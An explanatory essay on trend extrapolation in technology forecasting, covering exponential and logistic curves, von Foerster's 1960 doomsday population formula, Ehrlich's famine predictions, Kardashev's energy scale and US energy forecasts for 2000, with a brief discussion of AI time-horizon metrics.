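# Why technology forecasters extrapolate whichever variable is surging

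## What a trend forecast is and what its critics say

Technology forecasters try to predict which machines and techniques people will invent, when they will arrive, how well they will perform and how fast they will spread. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. Governments and companies have since tried many methods, including expert panels and scenarios. One of the simplest is trend extrapolation, fitting a curve to a quantity's past values and extending it into the future.

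Long-range forecasts of this kind have often rested on one fast-growing quantity: world population around 1960, energy use up to the 1970s, travel speed in the 1950s and 1960s, the number of transistors on a chip from 1965, and the computing power used to train AI models since 2018. Critics argue that forecasters extrapolate whatever is surging in their own day, but that the surge then ends and the next large change comes from somewhere else.

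### The four steps

A trend forecast has four steps: choose a variable, fit a curve to its past values, extend the curve, and translate a future value into a claim about the world. *Planning Tools for Informed Decisions* (Vanston and Vanston, 1995) describes how working forecasters carry out the first three. The forecaster identifies the characteristics that matter most to a technology's performance, finds a number that measures them, looks for a pattern in its past values, and extends the pattern. One example is the number of calls a telephone company handled per employee over about a century.

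The fourth step is easy to miss because it often takes up a single sentence. For example, a forecaster may go from "calls per employee will double" to "the company will need half the staff." A manager would act on the second claim, which holds only if the total number of calls stays flat.

Every step calls for judgement. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* and noted that success depends on picking a suitable curve. The choice of which period to extrapolate from matters as much. An essay from the Hudson Institute, an American policy research organisation, describes a hypothetical country whose economy grew by 2% a year for a long time and by 6% a year for the past decade. Over the next thirty years, the slower rate would multiply the economy by 1.8 and the faster one by 5.7. To choose between them, the analyst has to work out why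 growth changed. As a rule of thumb, Vanston and Vanston suggested extending a curve for about half as long as the trend has already lasted, provided that the forces behind it, such as demand and budgets, stay in place.

Critics are mainly suspicious of how forecasters choose the variable. They think forecasters choose it by salience, meaning how much attention the public and experts are paying to it at the time. The variable is usually also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for something harder to measure, such as progress or intelligence.

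A forecast can therefore go wrong in two ways. In a trend error, the quantity stops following its curve. *Ruthless Extrapolation*, from the blog Do the Math, borrows an example from *The Simpsons*, in which an orthodontist horrifies a girl's mother with a picture of the girl's teeth projected forward at their current rate of growth, though teeth stop growing. In a proxy error, the quantity follows its curve but the expected consequence does not come. For example, someone who buys more books every year and expects to be well read by fifty may keep buying them but leave most unopened. Waiting for more data will expose a trend error, but exposing a proxy error also requires measuring the consequence, in this case by asking what the buyer has read.

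### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Under exponential growth a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. If N is the quantity, N₀ its starting value and r its growth rate, then

N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate r has a constant doubling time of about 0.69/r years, so something that grows by 7% a year doubles roughly every ten years. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line, and the forecaster can extend it with a ruler. Vanston and Vanston reported that most new technologies improve in this way over a significant part of their development.

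Hyperbolic growth is faster, because the growth rate itself rises with size. In the simplest case the increase per year is proportional to N², which gives

N(t) = 1/(a(T − t))

where a is a constant and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A quantity that stands a hundred years short of T doubles in fifty years, again in twenty-five, again in twelve and a half, and so packs an unlimited number of doublings into the century. David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to the history of economic growth, and its extension implied infinite growth this century. Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On* treats that infinity as an abstraction, to be read as the fastest growth possible before some limit bites. Anyone who publishes such a curve knows in advance that a trend error is coming, and can only hope that it comes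 late.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. The quantity grows at the rate r multiplied by (1 − N/K), a factor that is close to 1 at the start and shrinks to zero as N nears the ceiling:

N(t) = KN₀e^(rt) / (K − N₀ + N₀e^(rt))

The result is an S-shaped curve. It starts like an exponential, climbs fastest at its turning point, at half the ceiling, and then levels off. Many writers call it a sigmoid, although that word covers other S-curves too.

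### Why early data cannot tell them apart

An exponential curve and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 can both start at 1 with the same growth rate.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 6.6 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The 9% gap is hard to notice because the forecaster does not know the true growth rate and has to estimate it from the same data. An exponential whose rate is just 2% lower (6.86% a year, say, instead of 7%) also passes through 91 at that moment, and it stays within 5% of the logistic until then. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By the time the logistic reaches 500, this exponential is at about 870, and the gap keeps widening.

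Real ceilings can be even harder to estimate, because growth need not slow in the smooth way the logistic formula assumes. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling. Two such curves with ceilings ten times apart are identical early on, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate early data could not distinguish them.

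People who fit S-curves anyway tend to set the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fits place the turning point close to the present, and that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. They cite a July 2020 paper that forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. The physicist Theodore Modis, who championed S-curves and had fitted well over ten thousand of them, also described a general bias towards a low ceiling in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He admitted that his own forecast for American Nobel laureates had come out 18% too low after ten years. Good estimates need late data. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis concluded from some 35,000 simulated fits that if the data cover at least half of the curve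 and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error on the ceiling stays under 20% with 90% confidence. By the halfway point, however, the curve has already reached its turning point, which is the event most people wanted to foresee.

Neither side can therefore use early data to show whether an exponential will continue or when an S-curve will bend.

### Stross, Frase and a reply

The best-known version of the criticism comes from the science fiction writer Charles Stross, in a 2007 talk to an engineering consultancy in Munich that he published as *Shaping the future*. Until about 1800, he said, nobody travelled faster than a horse could gallop. The upper limit on speed then began to rise, fastest between 1920 and 1950, and almost stopped rising after 1970. Around 1950 people pictured a future of faster transport, but the large gains came in computing, which hardly anyone was watching.

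According to Stross, computing power had started to climb steeply in the late 1930s and 1940s. Observers in 1950 therefore had two rising curves to choose from, and they extended the famous one, so their choice reflected salience more than growth. Stross also gave examples of this attention: boys in the 1920s wanted to drive steam locomotives, politicians in the 1930s preached "air-mindedness", and software engineers had prestige in the 1990s.

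To him, computing in 2007 looked much like transport in the 1930s, with everyone expecting huge gains in speed. But a circuit cannot have more components than atoms, so the growth in component counts would have to stop. He said of computers and microprocessors, "They're yesterday's future, and tomorrow will be about something else." He added that speed was an imperfect proxy for what computers could do. The problems they could solve had not grown in complexity as quickly as the machines had grown in speed, because the work a problem demands often rises much faster than its size.

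The argument rests on one completed case, transport, and an analogy. Stross himself still extrapolated, making a trend forecast with all four steps. Ten euros bought about a gigabyte of flash memory in 2007; he projected that it would buy a hundred gigabytes in 2017 and ten terabytes in 2027, and concluded that people would record their entire lives. He left out human-like artificial intelligence because he would not assume that breakthrough. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist whose idea of a technological singularity Stross discussed in the talk, had been stricter two years earlier. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and recommended working out several scenarios instead.

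*The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) applied Stross's argument to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *Race Against the Machine*, which extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, far into the future. The bloggers Kevin Drum and Matt Yglesias had found this persuasive, and Drum expected AI to go from a tenth of a human brain to a whole one so quickly that it would seem to come from nowhere. In response, Peter Frase drew an exponential and an S-curve that share their first stretch, and marked an X on the shared part. An observer at the X cannot tell which curve lies ahead. The drawing does not show which curve is more likely, but Frase thought the S-curve was more likely for microprocessors, based on Stross's generalisation that new fields speed up and then reach a plateau.

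He also conceded, again borrowing from Stross, that overlapping S-curves can add up to growth that looks exponential, with each new technology picking up as an older one slows. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates something broad, such as the size of the economy, may be right even though every underlying technology levels off.

A reply came fifteen years later in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander grants that every exponential ends but argues that it is hard to predict when. United Nations demographers, for instance, have kept forecasting that falling birth rates were about to level off while the rates went on falling. For a trend whose causes nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law as the default, which gives the trend an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it has lasted so far. If the current run of AI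 progress is counted from 2019, it has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. By the same arithmetic, Vanston and Vanston's "half as long" has a two-in-three chance of being right.

However, Lindy's law applies only if the observer comes upon the trend at a random moment in its life. A forecaster who chooses a quantity because it has become famous doesn't meet that condition. If fame tends to come late in a surge, less of the trend remains than the law suggests, and the critics' point about salience becomes relevant to the forecast's accuracy.

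### Three claims to test

The criticism bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One criticism is that forecasters chose their variables because they were salient. Testing this requires looking at what else they could have extrapolated at the time and whether they had reasons beyond the surge itself. If they did pick variables when their growth was most extreme, regression to the mean would predict slower growth afterwards.

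Another criticism is that the forecasts failed. This can only be judged by checking past forecasts against what happened, because salient variables can stay on trend for decades while obscure ones depart from it within a year. The check has to include forgotten forecasts, since critics tend to cite memorable failures, and it has to separate trend errors from proxy errors.

The last is that the metrics now used for AI have the same fault. One of the most prominent is the time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a horizon of four minutes at a 50% success rate. The evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*,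 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found a turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. They offered the curve as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts were, but did not predict a plateau. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the next model released departed from their curve. Sandberg and colleagues had already warned readers to distrust turning points placed just before the present.

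That episode concerns only trend error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also examines how useful the horizon is as a measure of capability. Adding points to METR's graph cannot settle that question, wherever they fall.

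## Population: the 1960 forecast of infinite growth in 2026

Around 1960 the world's population was growing faster than ever before. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates in many countries while birth rates stayed high (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the period's most famous extrapolation of that growth. They calculated that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and Heinz von Foerster was a physicist by training.

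### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from ordinary exponential growth. If N is the population and a is the number of births minus deaths per person per year, then

dN/dt = aN

Von Foerster and colleagues called *a* the population's "productivity", which here does not mean economic output. If *a* is constant, the population *N* grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because animals in a crowded space compete for food. This produces a logistic curve. Such curves had fitted the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

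Humans, the three authors argued, are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better protection from hazards and better living conditions, so that a rises with N. They tried the form

a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives

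dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by the power of N and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the date t₀. The left-hand side is an inverse power of the population, so when it reaches zero the population is infinite. Solving for N gives the formula of the paper, with K standing for (k/a₀)^k:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

When k is 1, this is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The annual growth rate is k divided by the number of years left until t₀. With k near 1, population grows by about 1.5% a year when 66 years remain and about 10% a year when 10 remain.

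### The fit to two thousand years of estimates

A search of the literature gave von Foerster and colleagues 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They left out any that seemed only to repeat another source, and chose the three constants by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. They found:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
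- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026 gives roughly the same result as the formula.

The 1960 forecasters also argued that their date was stable. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his day to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Newer reconstructions of past population undermine this. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko uses them to fit a similar curve to the years from 10,000 BCE to 1700, and it reaches infinity in 3130, eleven centuries after the 2026 forecast. Growth then roughly quadrupled in speed around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.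 On these figures, Charlemagne and Elizabeth I would have missed the date by far more than the 1960 paper allowed.

### What was a joke and what was meant

The exact day was a joke. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and the calculated date of 2026.87 does fall in the middle of November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, reminded Gibbs that the paper gives the date an error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran the curve backwards "for fun" and found that a population of one person, their "Adam", would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

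According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster used the equation to catch the public's attention and show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. He did not expect the population to become infinite.

Von Foerster and colleagues were serious about both their theory of coalitions and their conclusion about food. Pessimists at the time warned of starvation, but they thought that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They predicted that people would run out of room instead: "They will be squeezed to death." To prevent this, they called for a "peoplo-stat", a population thermostat that would keep births level with deaths. At the time, that meant halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family. The suggestions they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on larger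 families.

The systems scientist Luis Rocha argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the 1960 paper was about this kind of control, and that judging it as a failed prediction misunderstands it. That is a fair reading of the 1960 paper's last page. The forecast was conditional on growth continuing as before. But von Foerster and his coauthors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, so it is reasonable to ask how long the condition held.

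### The formula against the actual population

For the start of 1960, when 66.87 years remained, the formula gives 1.79 × 10¹¹ divided by 66.87^0.99, or 2.8 billion people. The same calculation for later years gives the following.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1977 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 1.13 |
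| 2005 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 1.30 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 12 |

*Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (Keyfitz, 1977) gives the actual figure for 1977, and *Population Equation* (Dahl, 2005) gives the one for 2005. Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026) gives the United Nations estimate for 2025. Population has recently grown by 70 to 80 million a year, which implies about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026.

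For more than thirty years, the formula's estimates were slightly too low. They crossed the actual population in the mid-1990s and were far too high within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also found that the formula held until the 1990s. Population was doubling about every 30 years when the forecast was published in 1960. The formula predicted that it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

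Human biology would have kept the population from following the formula well before 2026. Hardly any country has grown by more than 4% a year through births alone, and the formula passes that rate in about 2002. A forecaster in 1960 could have worked this out without knowing future birth rates.

### The dispute with demographers

*Science* printed several letters about the paper in 1961. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most of his colleagues had taken it as a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that fertility and mortality might be enough to explain a fruit fly population but not a human one, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. They suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help if the equations still confused him.

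In April 1962 they published another letter, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers generally call their figures projections, meaning that they show what would happen if birth and death rates followed a stated path. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. If the population turns out differently, an agency that published a projection can say that the assumed rates did not occur, yet governments plan schools and food supplies around the number as if it were a forecast. The Doomsday paper has the same ambiguity, since its title gives a date but its subtitle contains an "if".

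For a long time the data supported von Foerster's forecast. Two later contributions to *Science*, both listed in *Papers on World Population* by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, compared the curve with new data. In 1975, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" found that population was keeping up with it. In 1987, Umpleby reported that population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1990 he described the dispute as a scientific revolution, in which demographers assumed that population tends towards stability while natural scientists observed instability.

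Both checks were correct about the size of the population, but its growth rate had already started to fall. According to Open Philanthropy's David Roodman, growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The formula gives 1.7% for 1968, so population was then growing faster than the formula predicted. For 1987 it gives 2.5%, a rate the world had never reached. Population was still ahead of the formula that year only because of the lead it had built up earlier.

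This also explains why researchers date the end of the trend so differently. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, puts the departure from the hyperbola at 1960, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts it a few years after the Doomsday paper. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the divergence becomes evident in the late 1970s. Growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s and fell below the rate the formula needed around 1975, but the total did not fall below the curve until the mid-1990s, so someone who watched only the total would have noticed the error about a quarter of a century late.

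### Why growth slowed

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Death rates usually fall first, so population surges, and birth rates follow some decades later, a sequence demographers call the demographic transition. Once most children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. Contraception makes smaller families easier to plan, while longer schooling and paid work for women make each child more costly to raise.

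The world has now almost reached the family size that von Foerster and colleagues wanted their peoplo-stat to enforce. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author estimate that women were having an average of about 2.2 children or fewer in 2026, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Some governments restricted births, most drastically China's, but fertility also fell in rich and poor countries that had no such policy. Population continues to rise because the large generations born in earlier decades are still having children.

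*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) identifies three long stretches of hyperbolic growth, the last from 1400 to 1950. Each of the two interruptions between them was followed by a new period of hyperbolic growth, so history alone gave a forecaster in the 1970s some reason to treat a slowdown as temporary. But this slowdown had a different cause, since earlier populations had not slowed down by choosing small families while they grew richer.

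### Where population is expected to peak

Yakovenko re-examined the 1960 formula using data up to 2023. He plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line sloping down to zero. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to such a line, and a slightly more general curve fits from 1700. The line reaches zero in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. After 2000 the points bend upwards, away from zero.

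To follow the bend, Yakovenko borrowed a technique from physics for keeping a quantity from reaching zero, and replaced the hyperbola with

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

Far from t₀, the new constant τ hardly matters, and the curve follows the old hyperbola. Near t₀, τ keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the curve peaks at C/τ instead of going to infinity. With C = 2.63 × 10¹¹ and τ = 32 years, Yakovenko forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The curve is symmetrical, so population then falls as quickly as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

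The population is already on course to exceed this forecast. The forecast uses World Bank data, which put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. If some 70 million people are added each year, the total will pass the predicted peak of 8.23 billion around the end of 2025, more than four years early. The curve fits three centuries of data well, but this is little evidence for its second half, because no data yet exist for the decline. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two late, which he considers a small error on the scale of human history.

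Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author expect world population to peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. The United Nations expects a later and higher peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, a projection that Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still reported as current in July. The forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about future birth rates, which the UN has often expected to level off. Yakovenko notes that UN demographers have moved their expected peak earlier. If fertility keeps falling in most countries, as in the trends Fernández-Villaverde examined, the UN figure is too high.

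### Counting by age group

Official demographers in von Foerster's day divided each population by age and sex instead of fitting a curve to the total. They applied a death rate to each group and moved the survivors up to the next age. Then they applied birth rates to the women of childbearing age, added the babies as a new youngest group, and repeated the procedure for the next period. The method cannot produce an infinite population, because the number of births depends on the number of women.

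The United Nations projected the population in 2000 more accurately than the 1960 formula did. Its medium variant was about 6.3 billion in 1958 and about 6.1 billion in 1963. The actual number was between 6.1 and 6.2 billion, so the first projection was off by about 3% and the second by about 1%. The 1960 formula gave 6.9 billion, which was about 13% too high and close to the 7.0 billion in the high variant that the United Nations published in 1963.

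Projections by age group are only as accurate as the birth and death rates put into them. In 1951, before the fall in death rates had shown its full effect, the United Nations projected at most about 3.6 billion people for 1980. The actual number was 4.4 billion. Von Foerster's formula gives 4.0 billion for that year, which was closer. The demographers then revised their rates as new data arrived, and by 1963 they had allowed for both the surge and a later decline in fertility. Von Foerster's formula could not take in new data on fertility this way because its three constants were fixed.

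### Ehrlich's famine forecasts

Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich made the period's best-known forecast about the consequences of population growth. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s, as Dahl recounts. The fear was widespread and had some basis. In 1966, the United States shipped wheat to India to avert a famine, on the condition that India speed up its family planning campaign, according to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*.

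Population kept rising quickly, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 5 billion in 1990. Famines occurred in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but none on the scale Ehrlich described. Farmers adopted new varieties and methods, and food production grew along with the population, as *Population decline* explains. Ehrlich made a proxy error by using population to stand for hunger. He had written that people would starve whatever emergency programmes anyone started, so his defenders could not save the forecast by arguing that warnings like his prompted the effort that prevented the famines.

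In a 1971 speech, Paul Ehrlich predicted that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a group of impoverished islands with 70 million hungry inhabitants. The country had about 59 million people in 2000, so his number was wrong, but his larger mistake was expecting them to be poor and hungry.

Some demographers questioned the proxy at the time. In 1968 Coale, who had also written against von Foerster, told the Population Association of America that a United States with half as many people could still ruin its drinking water and poison its air if it let waste flow freely. The damage, he argued, depends on what people do as well as how many there are. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* treats this as an implicit criticism of Ehrlich. Coale's objection also applies to food. Von Foerster and colleagues were right about food in 1960, when they wrote that technology would keep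 up, although their population curve later failed.

### Population as a cause of invention

There was another reason to extrapolate population besides fame. Many economists think that for most of history, population size helped determine how fast technology improved, and technology in turn determined how many people could live.

The argument is that when farmers found a better way to grow wheat, more of their children survived, and the gain went into a larger population instead of higher living standards. A larger population contained more people who might have the next idea. Unlike most goods, an idea can be used by one person without leaving less for anyone else, so a single discovery can help everybody. Each generation was therefore slightly larger than the last, invented slightly more, and could support a generation that was larger still.

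Yakovenko writes this as a pair of equations, in which F stands for knowledge, technology and everything else that helps people to multiply:

dN/dt = FN/b

dF/dt = NF/c

Here b and c are constants. The growth rate of population depends on F, and the growth rate of F depends on population. Together, the equations make population's growth rate equal to a constant plus N/c. Once N is large, the constant hardly matters, so dN/dt is close to N²/c, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. The hyperbola thus follows from a claim about causes. The fit to old population estimates is weak evidence for that claim, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Yakovenko himself treats fossil fuels as the main cause of growth after 1700.

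Roodman studied the same feedback in the whole economy. In his example, labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 unit and together yield 1 unit of output. Over one generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6. This tripling multiplies output by 3 × 3, to 36. If technology stays fixed, the acceleration disappears.

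Roodman's statistical model of world output since 10,000 BCE, which allows for random shocks, puts the median date of infinite output at 2047. Open Philanthropy published the result with his warnings that growth was faster than the model predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower since 1990. He reads the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, and thinks that some further explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI. If machines could do research, greater wealth could again lead to more inventors, without anyone having more children.

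The feedback weakened in the twentieth century because the surplus of births over deaths fell in the countries that grew richest. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that a higher standard of living would raise that surplus. Much of the evidence against this assumption was available in 1960. Birth rates had dropped across western Europe and North America between the late nineteenth century and the 1930s, and demographers had based the theory of the demographic transition on this decline. The post-war baby boom made the older pattern easier to overlook, and a single world total hid the difference between countries that had been through the transition and those that had barely begun it.

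## Energy use: long-range forecasts from coal to data centres

Forecasters used energy as a measure of progress long before the population forecasts of 1960. Almost everything an economy makes or moves needs energy, so growth in energy use seemed safe to extrapolate.

### Coal as a measure of progress

The American historian Henry Adams based a law of history on coal. In a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he wrote that nineteenth-century society had agreed to measure its progress by coal output. He estimated that the power people obtained from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, about 7% a year. Part of this growth came from better engines, which by his reckoning got three to four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage must have grown by about 5% a year. Adams checked his rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in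 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

He wrote that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power." The dynamos at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair had already led him to imagine "infinite costless energy within a generation", according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?* A doubling every ten years would have multiplied power about a thousandfold over the twentieth century, but world energy use rose about ninefold. Engines and power stations also became several times more efficient, but useful power still grew by a few dozen times at most.

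In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons studied the growth of coal use and concluded that, because England's coal was finite, the country could either burn it quickly and enjoy brief glory or burn it slowly and fade. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range energy forecasts, notes that oil and other new technologies proved him wrong.

### Kardashev's scale

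In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev asked how strong a signal another civilisation would have to send for astronomers on Earth to detect it. He sorted civilisations by the power they use. Type I uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what humanity used at the time. Type II uses 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of a star like the Sun, and Type III uses 4 × 10³⁷ watts, the output of a galaxy. Many later writers describe Type I as a future stage at which a civilisation captures all the sunlight that reaches its planet. Nick Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, found that this idea came from the astronomer Carl Sagan and later popularisers, not Kardashev.

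Kardashev assumed that energy use grows by 1% a year. At a constant growth rate r, the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor F is

t = ln F / ln(1 + r)

Going from Type I to Type II means increasing energy use by a factor of 10¹⁴. The formula gives about 3,240 years, which Kardashev rounded to 3,200, and he put Type III at 5,800 years. These times depend heavily on the growth rate, r. Gurovich (2026) points out in *Kardashev's Conundrum* that Kardashev also cited growth rates of 3–4% a year. At those rates, humanity would reach Type II in 800 to 1,100 years.

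Gurovich fitted an exponential to world energy use from 1965 to 2024, found growth of 2.0% a year and concluded that the data rule out 1%. That is true for those sixty years, but Kardashev used 1% as a cautious average over thousands of years, which sixty years of faster growth do not refute. Gurovich also found that a straight line, adding about 0.24 trillion watts every year, fits the data as well as the exponential does, which is more damaging to Kardashev's forecast. Humanity would reach Type II about 1,600 years after Kardashev's paper if the exponential continues, but would take more than a million billion years if growth is linear.

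*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) calls Kardashev's continuous growth in energy use "only a speculation rather than a conclusion". Several of its scenarios for the next thousand years end with energy use no longer growing, and only one ends with growth near 1%.

### American forecasts for the year 2000

Many energy forecasters in the United States chose 2000 as their end year, so their forecasts can already be checked, while Kardashev's dates are still very far off. The country used about 103 exajoules of primary energy in 2000. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before it is converted into electricity or motion. Craig and colleagues compared this figure with dozens of forecasts, mostly from the 1970s, and found that it was at the very bottom of the forecast range.

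| Forecast | Published | Exajoules in 2000 | Excess over actual | Excess growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future | 1963 | 141 | 37% | 0.8 points |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | 95% | 2.4 points |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 172 | 67% | 2.1 points |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% | 2.3 points |

The last column gives the average amount by which each forecast overstated annual growth from its publication onwards.

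In the last official forecast before the oil crisis, produced for the Department of the Interior, Walter Dupree and James West expected energy use to grow by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. This did not look extravagant, given that American energy use, including firewood, had grown by an average of 2.9% a year since 1650, according to Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011).

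A small difference in growth rates matters a great deal over 28 years. Working backwards from 201 exajoules at 3.6% a year gives about 75 exajoules for 1972. Growth at 3.6% multiplies that by 2.7. Actual growth was about 1.1% a year, which multiplies it by 1.4, so the forecast was almost twice the true figure. More generally, if a forecaster overstates annual growth by d, the forecast after T years is too high by a factor of about

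e^(dT)

With d at 0.024 and T at 28, the factor is 1.96. The later forecasts also look worse under this formula. Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson had six years of data after the 1973 oil embargo, yet they overstated annual growth by about as much as Dupree and West had. Their figure for 2000 was closer mainly because the error had less time to compound.

Wrong price assumptions do not explain Hudson and Jorgenson's error either. They used an econometric model, a set of equations relating energy use to prices and income, with the strength of each relationship estimated from past data. They assumed that oil would cost roughly $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars, and both assumptions were about right. Alan Sanstad, Jonathan Koomey and Skip Laitner later found that such models produce the correct consumption for 2000 only with prices several times higher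 than the real ones. They attributed this to the way the models handled technology, which could not improve in response to events.

More elaborate methods did not necessarily help. William Huss examined electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982 and found that econometric techniques did no better than trend extrapolation and judgement. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at an international research institute in Austria, reproduced the results of the institute's multimillion-dollar energy study almost exactly, using a hand calculator and a few of the study's input assumptions.

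### Electricity's share and the market for nuclear plants

In the 1960s Chauncey Starr, an American engineer and advocate of nuclear power, extrapolated the share of US primary energy used to generate electricity. That share had grown by about 2.6% a year for decades, and the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Starr extended the line to 2000, where it reached 50%, but the actual share that year was 33%.

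Starr's line would have reached 100% around 2027. A share cannot go higher than that, so the line had to bend at some point, but Craig and colleagues found that he did not consider where. A logistic curve would have allowed for the ceiling, though Starr would still have had to guess when growth would slow. His extrapolation ignored what electricity cost and what people would use it for.

Starr made a similar assumption about total energy use. Since the Second World War, it had risen in a straight line with gross national product (GNP), the value of what the country's residents produce. He assumed that this relation would hold and that GNP would keep growing at its post-war rate. After 1973 the economy grew more slowly and needed less energy for each dollar of output, so both assumptions made his forecast too high.

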